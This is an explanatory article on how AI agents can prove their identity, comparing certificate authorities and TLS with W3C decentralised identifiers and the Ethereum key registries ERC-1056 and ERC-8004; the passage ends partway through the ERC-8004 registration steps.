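# Decentralised identifiers and on-chain key registries for authenticating AI agents

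## How do certificate authorities vouch for keys, and why look for a replacement?

Decentralised identifiers and on-chain key registries are two ways of recording which cryptographic key belongs to whom. Developers have begun to use them for AI agents, which are software built on a language model that acts for a person or organisation, for example by calling services or making payments. An agent can prove who it is by signing messages with a secret number, its private key, but the signature proves little unless the recipient knows whose key it is. On the web, organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) sign certificates stating which key belongs to which name. Decentralised identifiers and on-chain registries aim to do the same job without a CA. A decentralised identifier (DID) resolves to a document that lists the identifier's keys, in a format that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)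 has standardised. An on-chain registry is a program on a blockchain that records which keys belong to which identifier.

### Signatures and bearer tokens

A key pair consists of a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which the owner gives to anyone who wants it. Software that holds the private key can compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from a well-made public key. Because messages can be long, the signer usually starts by applying a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one character of the message produces a completely different hash. For a message *m*, hash function *H*, private key *sk* and public key *pk*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*,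 *H*(*m*)). The verifier computes Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *s*) and gets "true" only if the signature fits both the message and the key.

An eavesdropper could record a valid signature and send it again later. To prevent this, the verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and asks the agent to sign it. An old signature is useless because it covers an old nonce. Careful protocols also include the verifier's name in the signed message. Otherwise, a dishonest service could pass a bank's challenge to the agent as its own and hand the agent's answer to the bank.

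Many agents use a cruder method, the bearer token, which is a secret string that gives access to whoever presents it. API keys, which online services issue to their customers' software, are the common example. The client sends the whole secret with each request, so copies can end up in the service's logs and in any system along the way that reads the traffic. A private key, by contrast, never has to leave its owner's machine, although a thief who obtains it can sign just as well as the owner. When several agents share an API key, the service also cannot tell which of them made a request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

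A digital signature does not prove who owns the key that made it. Suppose a traveller's agent wants to book a seat with an airline's agent at the address booking.example. The traveller's agent asks for the airline's public key, but an attacker on the network substitutes their own. Every signature the attacker then makes will verify against that key, and the traveller will pay the attacker.

### From domain check to accepted certificate

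The airline can prevent this by getting a certificate for booking.example. Its server creates a key pair and applies to a CA, which must first check that the applicant controls the name. Under ACME, the usual protocol for automated issuance, the CA sends back a random string. The server publishes a response based on that string, either at a fixed web address under booking.example or in the domain's entry in the DNS, the internet's directory of names. The CA looks for the response from several points on the network, so that an attacker who has hijacked one route cannot easily fool it. The server also sends a request signed with its new private key to prove that it holds that key. The CA then signs the certificate, a small file in the X.509 format containing the domain name, public key, serial number and validity dates. For a basic certificate of this kind, the CA checks only that the applicant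 controls the domain, not that it is an airline.

When the traveller's agent connects, the server sends this certificate as part of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The agent's software checks that the name matches the address it is connecting to, that the certificate is within its validity dates, and that the CA's signature is valid. Checking the signature requires the CA's public key, which usually arrives in another certificate signed by a higher-ranking key. The chain must end at a root certificate already on the list of trusted roots kept by the maker of the browser, operating system or other client software. The server must also sign the opening messages of the connection, which include a random value from the client. This is challenge and response again, and it stops an impostor who has only copied the certificate, which is public.

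CAs, browsers and their shared rules make up the Web PKI (public-key infrastructure). The makers of client software, such as browsers, hold most of the power in it. The rulebook, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (2026), binds a CA only once they adopt and enforce it, and a CA they remove from their lists of trusted CAs has little left to sell. The main weakness of the design is that any CA on the list can generally certify any name.

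### DigiNotar and what followed

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed its failure for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. An intruder broke into the company's public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved through the office network, and on 1 July reached the segment that held the CA servers. The first rogue certificate dates from 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when an automated test that had been out of order started working again and found certificates missing from the company's records. Staff revoked the ones they found, declaring them no longer acceptable, and by the end of the month they thought the incident was over.

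DigiNotar had missed a rogue certificate covering every subdomain of google.com. On 28 August a Gmail user posted on a Google forum that the Chrome browser was refusing to open the site. Chrome ran an extra check on Google's own certificates that the standard rules did not require. Somebody had been using the rogue certificate to impersonate Google for weeks. DigiNotar had received requests to check its status from 298,140 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran, though the count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that there might be more, because the intruder had controlled all eight CA servers and somebody had tampered with the logs on them. The company kept its signing keys in a dedicated hardware module in a physically secured room, but the keys were active, so the intruder only needed to make the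 module sign. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

A CA can also fail without an intruder. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, reported recovering several private keys belonging to CAs run by the company eMudhra. Three were the numbers 4, 56 and 115. Anyone else who tried could have recovered the keys and signed certificates that software relying on those CAs would accept.

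After DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets domain owners see which certificates CAs have issued for their domains. Before issuing a certificate, the CA submits a near-final version to several logs. Each log operator returns a signed timestamp, promising to publish the entry within a set time, and the CA attaches these timestamps to the certificate. The major browsers refuse certificates without them. A log stores its entries in a Merkle tree: software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains, which the operator signs. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the root, and auditors who have kept earlier roots could detect it. Proving that an entry is in the tree takes about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries, or about 30 for a log of a billion certificates.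 With these logs, Google could have found the rogue certificate within a day or so of its issue. But Certificate Transparency does not stop a CA from wrongly issuing a certificate, and it only helps owners who watch the logs or pay someone to do so.

The other large change is that certificate lifetimes are getting shorter. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and software makers negotiate common rules, adopted its first Baseline Requirements in November 2011, with effect from July 2012. These allowed certificates to last 60 months. Under the schedule in the Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), the limit falls to about a month and a half.

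| Date of issue | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's members set these dates in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Of the 30 CAs that took part, 25 voted in favour and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. One reason given in the ballot is that a certificate records the facts on the day of issue, and those facts become out of date when a domain changes hands or somebody else gets hold of the key. Revocation is meant to deal with such cases, but it works only if several parties act in time and the client successfully looks up the certificate's status, whereas a client needs only a clock to tell that a certificate has expired.

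Some CAs are ahead of the timetable. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA, will cut its default certificate lifetime from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027 and to 45 in 2028 (*64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026). Browser makers are also preparing the Merkle Tree Certificate, a new format that can withstand quantum computers and combines the certificate with its transparency log. In *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, Ristić (2026) expects the format to be in production by roughly the end of 2027. Apple has already attached a seven-day validity rule to it (Ivezic, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, 2026).

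### Blockchains and agent protocols

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. A user changes it by signing a transaction with a private key. The computers check the signature, agree on the order of transactions by a fixed procedure, and add them in batches called blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so anyone who changed an old block would have to rewrite every later one and then get the rest of the network to accept the result. Some blockchains, most famously Ethereum, also store programs called smart contracts. A user calls one by sending it a transaction, usually for a fee, and every computer that validates the chain runs the same code and arrives at the same new state. A smart contract can therefore hold a table of identifiers and keys, with a rule that only the current holder of an entry may change it. Certificate Transparency logs link their records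 with hashes in a similar way, but they only publish what CAs have already signed, whereas a smart contract's code determines which changes to its table are valid.

Two protocols carry much of the traffic between agents and the outside world. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent find another and give it a task. Neither contains its own identity system. Otsuka and colleagues describe identity as outside MCP's scope by design, although its developers have added support for OAuth, the web's standard way of granting access through tokens. A2A lets an agent's operator sign the description that the agent publishes of itself, but leaves identity and permissions to other protocols. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez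 Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) points out that in practice A2A relies on standard web mechanisms, such as TLS with X.509 certificates. The traveller's agent can therefore learn that it has reached booking.example, but the airline learns much less about the traveller's agent.

### The case for replacement, and the reply

People who want an alternative to CAs for agents often begin with how many agents there could be. A company with a handful of websites may start thousands of copies of one agent at once and shut them all down an hour later. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human accounts in businesses, which found 144 for every human account. That count includes all kinds of automated accounts, so it is weak evidence about agents in particular, but agents add to the total. Agents are also easy to copy, and two instances with the same model and instructions are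 hard to tell apart unless each has its own key.

A more serious difficulty arises when agents from different organisations work together. Inside one company the IT department can decide which keys are genuine, but a trip may involve the agents of a traveller, an airline, a hotel and a travel agency, and no single department has authority over all of them. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, add that web access control developed around people who start a session and give their consent, and that it works poorly for software acting under delegated authority. They propose giving each agent a DID on a ledger that several organisations govern together. The agent could then replace its key (key rotation) without changing its identifier or asking a CA.

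Names are also a problem, because a publicly trusted web certificate is for a domain name or an IP address, and an agent running on somebody's phone typically has neither a domain nor a stable address. A platform that hosts ten thousand agents under one domain can easily get a certificate, but that certificate authenticates the platform without identifying which agent is speaking.

Agents also spend much of their time calling other services, which makes them clients, while the Web PKI mainly covers servers. The CA/Browser Forum's rules cover only certificates for servers on the public internet. Until recently, many CAs also marked ordinary web certificates as valid for identifying clients, but Let's Encrypt set 8 July 2026 as the last day for certificates of that type. According to webhosting.today (2026), those affected include operators of mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates,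 and they have to move to another CA. They can do so, but the largest free source of such certificates has gone.

Several of these points look weaker given what automated CAs already offer. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, and that any subscriber can request by changing a setting. They can also be issued for bare IP addresses, so a server with a fixed address needs no domain name. For agents that live only minutes, companies can run a private CA. SPIFFE, a system already common in data centres, examines a running program and automatically issues it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues, who find gaps in nearly every standard they examine, rate SPIFFE as ready for production, though it only identifies a program and doesn't determine what the program may do. Large numbers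 and short lives are therefore poor reasons to abandon certificates. A missing domain name is often easy to remedy too, since a company can give every agent a subdomain at almost no cost. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, describes DNSid, a project that ties each agent's identity to an existing domain name. The firm behind DNSid runs domain registries, so it has an interest in this approach.

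The problem of authenticating agents across organisations is harder to dismiss. A private CA works only for parties that have its root certificate on their list, and a hotel has no reason to hold the root of a traveller's software supplier. The two firms could exchange roots in advance, but doing this with thousands of possible partners would amount to building a second Web PKI. A subdomain makes the agent's name depend on the domain's owner, which suits an airline better than a private person who may want to change providers. DIDs appeal most when an agent acts for someone without a domain and calls a service that has never dealt with its operator. Even then, anyone can create a DID, so the hotel can't tell from the identifier alone who is behind it. In the Berlin proposal, agents must still show signed statements from third parties that the other side trusts, so those third parties take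 over part of the CA's work.

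## How does a decentralised identifier bind a key to an agent?

A DID is a line of text with three parts separated by colons. In did:example:trip-agent-7, the first part marks the string as a DID, the second names the DID method, and the third distinguishes this identifier from others of the same method. A DID method is a set of rules for creating, looking up, changing and deactivating one kind of DID. Software called a resolver follows those rules to find the identifier's list of keys, called the DID document.

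The W3C has standardised the form of the identifier and the document, but not where the document is stored. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) allows a method to use a blockchain, a peer-to-peer network, an ordinary database or even a centralised identity system run by one organisation. How decentralised a DID is therefore depends on its method.

Version 1.0 of the standard became a Recommendation, the W3C's term for a finished standard, on 19 July 2022 (W3C, 2022). The working group published version 1.1 on 5 March 2026 as a Candidate Recommendation, a stage at which it asks developers to build the features and test whether they work. Before version 1.1 can advance, every feature needs at least two working implementations, and the companion specification for looking up DIDs, *Decentralized Identifier Resolution (DID Resolution) v1* (Sabadello and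 Zagidulin, 2026), has to meet its own list of conditions. The companion specification was still a draft on 28 November, so developers who need a stable standard have only version 1.0.

### The document and its lists of keys

The agent in the running example belongs to a traveller, here called Maria. In the standard's terms the agent is the subject of the DID, and Maria is the controller, meaning whoever is entitled to change the DID document. Sporny and colleagues include autonomous software among the possible controllers, so an agent could control its own document. Maria has good reason to keep that power for herself. She holds an administrative key, which can change the document, and the agent gets an operational key for everyday signing. The document could look like this, with the keys shortened:

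```json
{
  "id": "did:example:trip-agent-7",
  "verificationMethod": [
    {
      "id": "did:example:trip-agent-7#admin-1",
      "type": "Multikey",
      "controller": "did:example:trip-agent-7",
      "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mkq8Rt...Vn3D"
    },
    {
      "id": "did:example:trip-agent-7#op-1",
      "type": "Multikey",
      "controller": "did:example:trip-agent-7",
      "publicKeyMultibase": "z6MkfW2c...uH7B"
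    }
  ],
  "authentication": ["#op-1"],
  "assertionMethod": ["#op-1"],
  "capabilityInvocation": ["#admin-1"]
}
```

Only the "id" line is required. Each entry under "verificationMethod" gives a public key and a label for it. A key that starts with "z6Mk" is for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. The three lists at the bottom show what each key is for. *Controlled Identifiers v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and colleagues, 2025), a finished W3C standard on which version 1.1 builds, defines these lists.

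- Keys under "authentication" prove that a party is acting as this identifier, for instance when it logs in.
- Keys under "assertionMethod" sign statements, such as a booking request or a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement by an issuer about the holder of an identifier.
- Keys under "capabilityInvocation" exercise a permission, such as permission to update the document or to call a protected service.

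A document can also list keys for setting up encryption, keys for passing permissions on to others, and network addresses for reaching the subject or its controller.

Under these rules, the verifier, the party checking the signature, must confirm both that the signature is mathematically valid and that the key is listed for the purpose at hand. If the agent tried to log in with the administrative key, the hotel would have to refuse, because "#admin-1" is not in the authentication list. Longley and colleagues urge controllers to use different keys for authentication and for permissions, and to protect the permission keys more strongly. Sporny and colleagues call it best practice to use each key for only one purpose, so a careful operator would give Maria's agent a third key for signing statements.

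The "capabilityInvocation" list covers both updates to the document and calls to outside services. The standard leaves each method to decide who may update the document. If a method accepts updates from any key on this list, an operator who adds the agent's operational key so that the agent can call a protected service also lets the agent rewrite its own document.

### A login, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to log in to a hotel's booking service that has never dealt with Maria. The W3C documents leave the exact login messages to other protocols, but a typical exchange goes as follows.

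1. The agent connects to the hotel's server over TLS and sends its DID. Anybody could send the same text, so the server treats it only as a claim.
2. The server picks a fresh nonce *r* and sends it to the agent, together with the hotel's own name.
3. The agent checks that the name matches the service it connected to. It combines the nonce, the hotel's name and its own DID into a message *m*, and computes the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) with its operational private key *sk*. It sends back *s* and the label of the key, did:example:trip-agent-7#op-1.
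4. The server drops everything from the # onwards and passes the DID to a resolver. The resolver checks that the DID has the right form and that it supports the method, then fetches the document by that method's rules. If the controller has deactivated the DID, the resolver returns a notice of that and no document.
5. The server checks that the "id" in the document is exactly the DID it asked about, that the document contains "#op-1", that "#op-1" is in the authentication list, and that the key has no expiry or revocation date in the past. It takes the public key *pk* from the entry and computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*).
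6. If every check succeeds, the server deletes the nonce, so that nobody can use the answer twice, and opens a session for the account attached to this DID.

The server has to start from the DID and look up the key from there. Each key entry has a "controller" field, but an attacker can publish a document that lists the attacker's key and names Maria's agent as its controller. Software that relied on the field alone would accept the attacker as Maria's agent. Longley and colleagues point out that the field is only an assertion, which a verifier has to confirm by finding the key in the named controller's own document.

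The same lookup makes key rotation simple for everyone else. When Maria wants to replace the agent's key, she uses her administrative key to publish a new version of the document with "#op-2" in place of "#op-1". The DID stays the same, so the agent keeps its account and nobody has to notify the hotel. If the hotel's resolver fetches the latest document at the next login, the old key fails, because a key missing from that document counts as revoked. Sporny and colleagues expect that layers of stored copies may eventually sit between resolvers and the original record, and a hotel that reads an outdated copy will still accept the old key.

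Verifying a signature on a lasting record requires the version of the DID document that was current when the agent signed. If Maria disputes a booking that her agent signed in March, and she replaced the key in June, the current document no longer contains the key the hotel needs to check the signature. Sabadello and Zagidulin's DID resolution specification lets a verifier request the document as it stood at a given time, though not every method supports this. The hotel also needs independent evidence of when the agent signed, because anyone who holds a retired key can sign a new message and backdate it.

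A resolver can be a library on the hotel's own machine or a service that another company runs. Sabadello and Zagidulin distinguish verifiable resolution, in which the resolver can guarantee that the document is correct as far as the method allows, from unverifiable resolution, in which it can't. A hotel that relies on somebody else's resolver without checking the result lets that resolver's operator decide who logs in, since a false document containing an attacker's key would pass step 5. Resolvers also support only some methods. If the hotel's resolver does not support the method Maria chose, it returns an error and her agent cannot log in, even with a valid signature.

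### Methods that need no blockchain

DID methods differ in step 4. Some, such as did:ethr, read the keys from a blockchain, but several others do not use one.

| Method | Where the resolver gets the document | What it takes to replace a key |
|---|---|---|
| did:key | Computes it from the identifier | Not possible |
| did:web | Downloads it from a web server | Write access to the server |
| did:webvh | Rebuilds it from a signed log on a web server | A new log entry signed by an update key |
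| did:webs | Checks it against a KERI log on a web server | A new signed event in the log |

The simplest is did:key. W3C CCG, the consortium's Credentials Community Group, describes the construction in its specification. Software generates a key pair, puts a short code for the type of key in front of the public key, and writes the result in base58, an alphabet of 58 letters and digits that leaves out easily confused characters such as 0 and O:

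DID = "did:key:z" + Base58(type code + public key)

For an Ed25519 key, the two bytes of code and 32 bytes of key become 47 characters, preceded by a "z" that indicates the encoding. To look up the DID, the resolver reverses the encoding and fills in a standard document, which it can do without a network connection. A different key produces a different identifier, so an attacker cannot attach another key to an existing identifier, and nobody has to vouch for the link between key and identifier.

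For the same reason, nobody can rotate the key. A new key means a new DID, and any accounts and credentials remain attached to the old one. If the key is stolen, the owner cannot deactivate the DID either. The standard DID document also lists the same key for every signing purpose, which rules out separate administrative and operational keys. W3C CCG strongly discourages the method for interactions that last weeks or months, and recommends long-lived use only with high confidence that hardware isolates the private key. These limits are acceptable for an agent that exists for an hour. *DID Method for Natural Persons*, from the European Commission's blockchain infrastructure (EBSI), requires a version of did:key for people and permits it for organisations that need neither formal accreditation nor key rotation.

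With did:web, the document is a file on a web server, and the identifier contains its address. Under the W3C CCG specification, did:web:booking.example points to a file named did.json in a standard folder on that site, and did:web:booking.example:agents:seat-sales points to booking.example/agents/seat-sales/did.json. A platform that hosts many agents under one domain can therefore give each its own DID and key, which its web certificate does not do. The resolver fetches the file over HTTPS, so did:web depends on domain names and CAs. The Agent Network Protocol, an open protocol for agents to find and contact one another, uses a closely related method, did:wba, which also keeps the document on a web server.

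Rotating a key under did:web only requires editing the DID document. The document can list an administrative key like Maria's, but resolvers do not check that this key signed a change. Longley and colleagues give the general rule that, when a document names no controller, control of it depends entirely on where it is stored. Anyone who can write to the right folder, which may include the hosting company and every administrator of the site, can therefore take over the agent's identity. Each edit also overwrites the previous version, so a verifier cannot look up which keys were valid in March.

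The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry association, publishes *The did:webvh DID Method*, which adds signatures and a verifiable history (the "vh" in the name). The controller keeps a log with one entry for each version of the document, instead of relying on a single file that anyone with access can overwrite. DIF released version 1.0 with three complete implementations.

The controller writes the first log entry, which contains the initial document with a placeholder wherever the identifier will go. The hash of this entry, called the self-certifying identifier or SCID, then replaces the placeholder and becomes part of the DID, as in did:webvh:SCID:booking.example. Each later entry contains a hash that links it to the one before, a timestamp, and a signature from a key authorised to make updates. To look up the DID, the resolver downloads the log, recomputes the SCID from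 the first entry and compares it with the one in the DID. It then checks each entry's hash and signature in order and takes the agent's keys from the last entry.

Someone who breaks into the web server cannot add a key to this log, because the new entry would need a signature from an update key. Rewriting the first entry would also fail, because its hash would no longer match the identifier. The intruder can still delete the log, or remove the most recent entries, which would bring a retired key back into use. A shortened log passes every check that the resolver can make from the log alone. OpenVTC's *did:webvh* describes how third parties called witnesses can approve entries, but their approval of an old entry doesn't prove that no newer one exists. A verifier will detect the missing entries if it has seen the longer log or can get a copy from someone else.

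The SCID stays the same when an agent moves to another domain, so the agent can keep its identity when a hosting contract ends. The controller can also publish a hash of the next update key in advance (pre-rotation), which helps if the current key is stolen. Older software can still use these identifiers because, as DIF explains, deleting "vh" and the SCID from the string gives a valid did:web identifier. Software that reads the identifier this way loses the protection of the history.

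KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure) also uses signed and linked logs of key changes, but its identifiers need not contain a web address. Software derives the identifier from the first event in the log, and the log can come from any server or directly from the agent. The did:webs method uses KERI on the web. WebOfTrust, a group that develops KERI software, describes a server that publishes the DID document beside the stream of KERI events, so that a resolver can check one against the other. The controller can require several keys to sign a change, so a thief with only one of them cannot make it. In *DID WebS Method Task Force*, the Trust over IP project presents did:webs as a secure version of did:web and compares the change to the web's move from HTTP to HTTPS. Its reasons are that attackers can hijack the web's trust infrastructure and that did:web makes a file on a server the only authority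 for the keys.

ToIP's *DID SCID Method Specification* calls such a log a microledger, and suggests storing the data used to verify it in several places to make an attack harder. It also contrasts newer methods with did:peer, an early self-certifying method for parties in direct contact, which has no public lookup or key rotation. A microledger links its entries by hash as a blockchain does, but no network of computers agrees on a single version. A dishonest controller can sign two continuations of the same log and show one to the hotel and the other to the airline. Each continuation is valid by itself, so the hotel and the airline will detect the deception only if they, or witnesses acting for them, compare what they received.

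### What a successful login proves

A successful login with did:key proves that the signer had access to the private key that matches the identifier. With did:web, it proves access to a key that the web server listed at the time of the lookup. With did:webvh or did:webs, it proves access to a key linked to the identifier's first entry by an unbroken series of authorised changes. None of these methods proves who the signer is. The W3C's implementation guide warns against assuming that did:example:xyzcorp belongs to XYZ Corp. Likewise, the string did:example:trip-agent-7 doesn't prove that Maria, or any travel agent, is behind it.

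The attacker who swapped the airline's key for their own can also try swapping a DID. Maria's agent can check a hotel's signature against the hotel's DID, but it first has to learn the right DID, and an attacker who controls the connection can supply their own instead. A person is unlikely to notice, because methods that generate identifiers without a central registry tend to produce long random strings. Sporny and colleagues leave it to other specifications to connect DIDs to names that people can recognise. The web-based methods put a domain name in the identifier, which helps when the domain is already familiar but does little for a private person without one.

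A controller can list other identifiers for the same subject in the "alsoKnownAs" field. An impostor can fill in this field as easily as the real owner, so Maria's agent should not trust a DID merely because its document claims a well-known hotel's address. Longley and colleagues advise treating two identifiers as equivalent only if each one's document names the other, and they strongly recommend independent evidence as well. They also treat a signature by a listed key as the controller's own, even if the controller has given that key to someone else. If a hosting company holds the operational key for Maria's agent, the hotel cannot tell from a signature whether the agent or an employee of the host produced it.

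A valid signature does not show that only one party has the key. Sporny and colleagues note that the rightful controller and a thief may both hold copies, and that cryptography alone cannot reveal this. They consider a DID login much stronger than a password, but expect sensitive or high-value operations to require additional evidence.

The entity a DID refers to can also change while its keys stay the same. Sporny and colleagues give the example of a sole trader who turns the business into a limited company and keeps using the same DID. The owner considers it the same business, although the tax authority treats it as a different one. An AI agent can change more quickly. Maria could replace the language model, instructions and tools behind trip-agent-7 in an afternoon without changing its DID document, and the hotel's next login check would still succeed.

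## How do on-chain key registries work?

When an agent's DID points to a blockchain, the hotel's resolver reads the keys from a smart contract instead of a web server. The hotel and the airline find the same keys if both read an up-to-date copy of the chain. This removes one weakness of the signed logs behind did:webvh and KERI, where a controller can show different versions of the log to different verifiers.

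Two contracts are especially relevant to agents. ERC-1056 holds keys for DIDs of the did:ethr method, and ERC-8004 is a registry made for AI agents. ERC stands for Ethereum Request for Comments, the series in which developers propose common conventions for contracts.

Both contracts identify people and software by their Ethereum accounts. A key-pair account belongs to whoever holds its private key. A contract account has no private key, and its code determines what it can do. One common example is the multisig wallet, which acts only after enough of its members have signed, such as two out of three. Every account has a 20-byte address. For a key-pair account, software computes the address from the public key *pk* with a hash function called Keccak-256:

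address = last 20 bytes of Keccak-256(*pk*)

### ERC-1056: every address starts as its own owner

Developers at uPort, an identity project, designed ERC-1056 because creating an identity on Ethereum cost too much. According to the published proposal, they wanted people, such as refugees, to be able to create an identity offline and for free. They also wanted people to be able to replace keys without changing their identifier.

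The did:ethr method lets a user create an identifier without sending a transaction to the registry contract. The user generates a key pair on their own device, computes its address and puts the address in a DID, such as did:ethr:0x4a…c1. A single copy of the contract serves everyone on a chain, and anyone can call its identityOwner function to look up who controls an address. If nobody has ever changed the entry, the function returns the address itself.

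A hotel can authenticate Maria's DID before the registry contract holds any data about it. Under the *ETHR DID Method Specification*, the resolver returns a default document with one key, labelled "#controller", which Maria can use to log in and sign statements. The key's entry contains her Ethereum address instead of her public key. Ethereum's signature scheme, ECDSA on the curve secp256k1, lets the hotel compute the public key from a signed message and its signature. The hotel then hashes that key and checks the result against the address in the document.

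Maria needs the contract once she wants to change something. Most changes use one of three kinds of call, which the contract accepts only from the current owner.

- changeOwner(identity, newOwner) hands control to another account, which can be a multisig wallet.
- addDelegate(identity, delegateType, delegate, validity) lets another address act for the identity for a given number of seconds. The type "sigAuth" allows it to log in, and "veriKey" allows it to sign statements.
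- setAttribute(identity, name, value, validity) publishes other data, also with a time limit. The name "did/pub/Ed25519/sigAuth", for example, announces an Ed25519 key for logging in, and names starting with "did/svc/" announce network addresses.

The calls revokeDelegate and revokeAttribute end a permission early. The owner's key serves as the administrative key, and a delegate's key serves as an operational key. Maria should create the DID from a key she keeps and add the agent's address as a delegate. If she created it from the agent's key, the agent would own the record.

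This separation is weaker than in the sample document for trip-agent-7, where the hotel had to refuse a login with the administrative key. The did:ethr specification requires every list of permitted uses in the document to include the owner's address. Maria can therefore always log in as the agent with her administrative key, although the agent's key cannot change the record.

Changing the owner does not remove the delegates. The new owner's address replaces the old one under "#controller", and the first key no longer controls the DID, even though its address remains part of it. But the agent's key stays valid until it expires or the new owner revokes it, so anyone who takes over a did:ethr identity has to check for leftover delegates. The contract also doesn't require a delegate's consent, so Maria could list a stranger's address without that person's knowledge.

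To deactivate the DID, Maria sets the owner to the zero address, which nobody can sign for. A resolver can't reliably detect this from what identityOwner returns, because an empty entry also means that an identity owns itself. The specification therefore requires the resolver to check the contract's history for the change and, if it finds it, to treat every key as permanently revoked.

Each change needs a transaction, and somebody has to pay the fee. If Maria has no ether, Ethereum's currency, she can sign the instruction and let a service submit it. The contract's documentation from 2018, in Socket's *Ethereum DID Registry*, lists what she signs to change the owner (‖ means that the parts follow one another):

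*h* = Keccak-256(0x19 ‖ 0x00 ‖ registry address ‖ nonce ‖ identity ‖ "changeOwner" ‖ new owner)

The nonce is a counter that stops anyone from submitting the same instruction twice on one chain. But the message doesn't identify the chain. If the registry has the same address on a second chain and the counters match, somebody could replay the instruction there and change a record that Maria meant to leave alone. The did:ethr specification suggests avoiding these calls, or making the owner a contract with its own, safer procedure.

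### Rebuilding the document from events

The contract produces an event for each successful change instead of storing a finished DID document. An event is a log entry that the blockchain keeps but that smart contracts can't read. The contract also stores ownership and delegates, so a payment contract could confirm that Maria's agent is a valid delegate. Attributes exist only as events, so the payment contract couldn't look up an Ed25519 key that Maria published with setAttribute.

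Searching the whole chain for one identity's events would be slow. The uPort developers therefore made each event include the number of the block with the previous change, and the contract stores the number of the latest. Suppose Maria has made three changes, with block numbers simplified:

| Block | Change | Previous change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Adds the agent's address as a "sigAuth" delegate for 90 days | None |
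| 250 | Publishes an Ed25519 key for signing statements, valid for a year | 100 |
| 400 | Hands control to a multisig wallet | 250 |

The resolver then works backwards.

1. It calls the function changed with Maria's original address and gets 400.
2. It fetches the events for that address in block 400, and finds the new owner and the number 250.
3. It does the same for block 250 and then block 100, where the chain of references ends.
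4. It starts from the default document and applies the changes from oldest to newest. The agent's address becomes "#delegate-1", the Ed25519 key becomes "#delegate-2", and the multisig wallet's address goes under "#controller".
5. It leaves out every key whose time limit has passed.

The last step means the agent loses access after 90 days even if Maria does nothing. Revoking a key early requires an extra transaction, but letting it expire does not. The labels are numbered by the count of changes, not the count of keys still in use, so "#delegate-2" refers to the same key after "#delegate-1" has expired.

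A verifier can use the same history to find which keys were valid when the agent signed Maria's booking in March. If the verifier adds a block number to the DID, the resolver ignores later events and compares the time limits with that block's timestamp. The hotel still needs separate evidence of the signing date.

Resolution takes longer as the number of changes grows, because the resolver has to follow every reference. The resolver should also wait until further blocks have followed a change, since the network occasionally replaces its most recent blocks. Most resolvers get the events from a hosting company's server, and a dishonest company could leave some out. Running a full copy of the chain avoids that dependence.

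The attribute mechanism also accepts newer kinds of key. The did:ethr specification gives an example with a 1,312-byte public key for ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Such a key can protect the agent's everyday signatures, but an owner using an ordinary Ethereum account still authorises changes to the registry record with a secp256k1 key. Transferring ownership to a contract that checks a quantum-resistant signature could protect those changes too.

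### ERC-8004: the agent as a transferable token

ERC-1056 can hold keys for any person, company or device, but it offers no way to find agents or learn what they do. ERC-8004 is meant to provide one. Its Identity Registry has been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026 (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*), and copies on other blockchains followed within days. A companion registry collects feedback about agents, and the standard describes a third for independent checks of their work.

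The Identity Registry represents each agent as a token under ERC-721, the standard behind non-fungible tokens (NFTs). An ERC-721 contract is essentially a table of numbered tokens and their owners. An owner can transfer a token or appoint operators to manage it. An agent's full identifier consists of the blockchain, the registry's address and the token number (the agentId). On Ethereum's main network, which is written eip155:1, the identifier is eip155:1:0x8004…a432 plus an agentId such as 22.

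Suppose Maria's agent also handles bookings for other travellers, and she wants services to find it. She would use the deployed contract's calls as follows, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry*.

1. She calls register. The contract creates a token, gives it the next free number, records her address as the owner, and emits an event that search services can pick up. It also enters her address as the agentWallet, a separate address attached to the agent.
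2. She writes a registration file with the agent's name, description, picture and services, and puts it online. The file also repeats the registry's address and the agentId, so that readers can match it with the token.
3. She calls setAgentURI to store a link to the file in the contract.
4. She replaces the agentWallet with an address whose key the running agent holds, by calling setAgentWallet.

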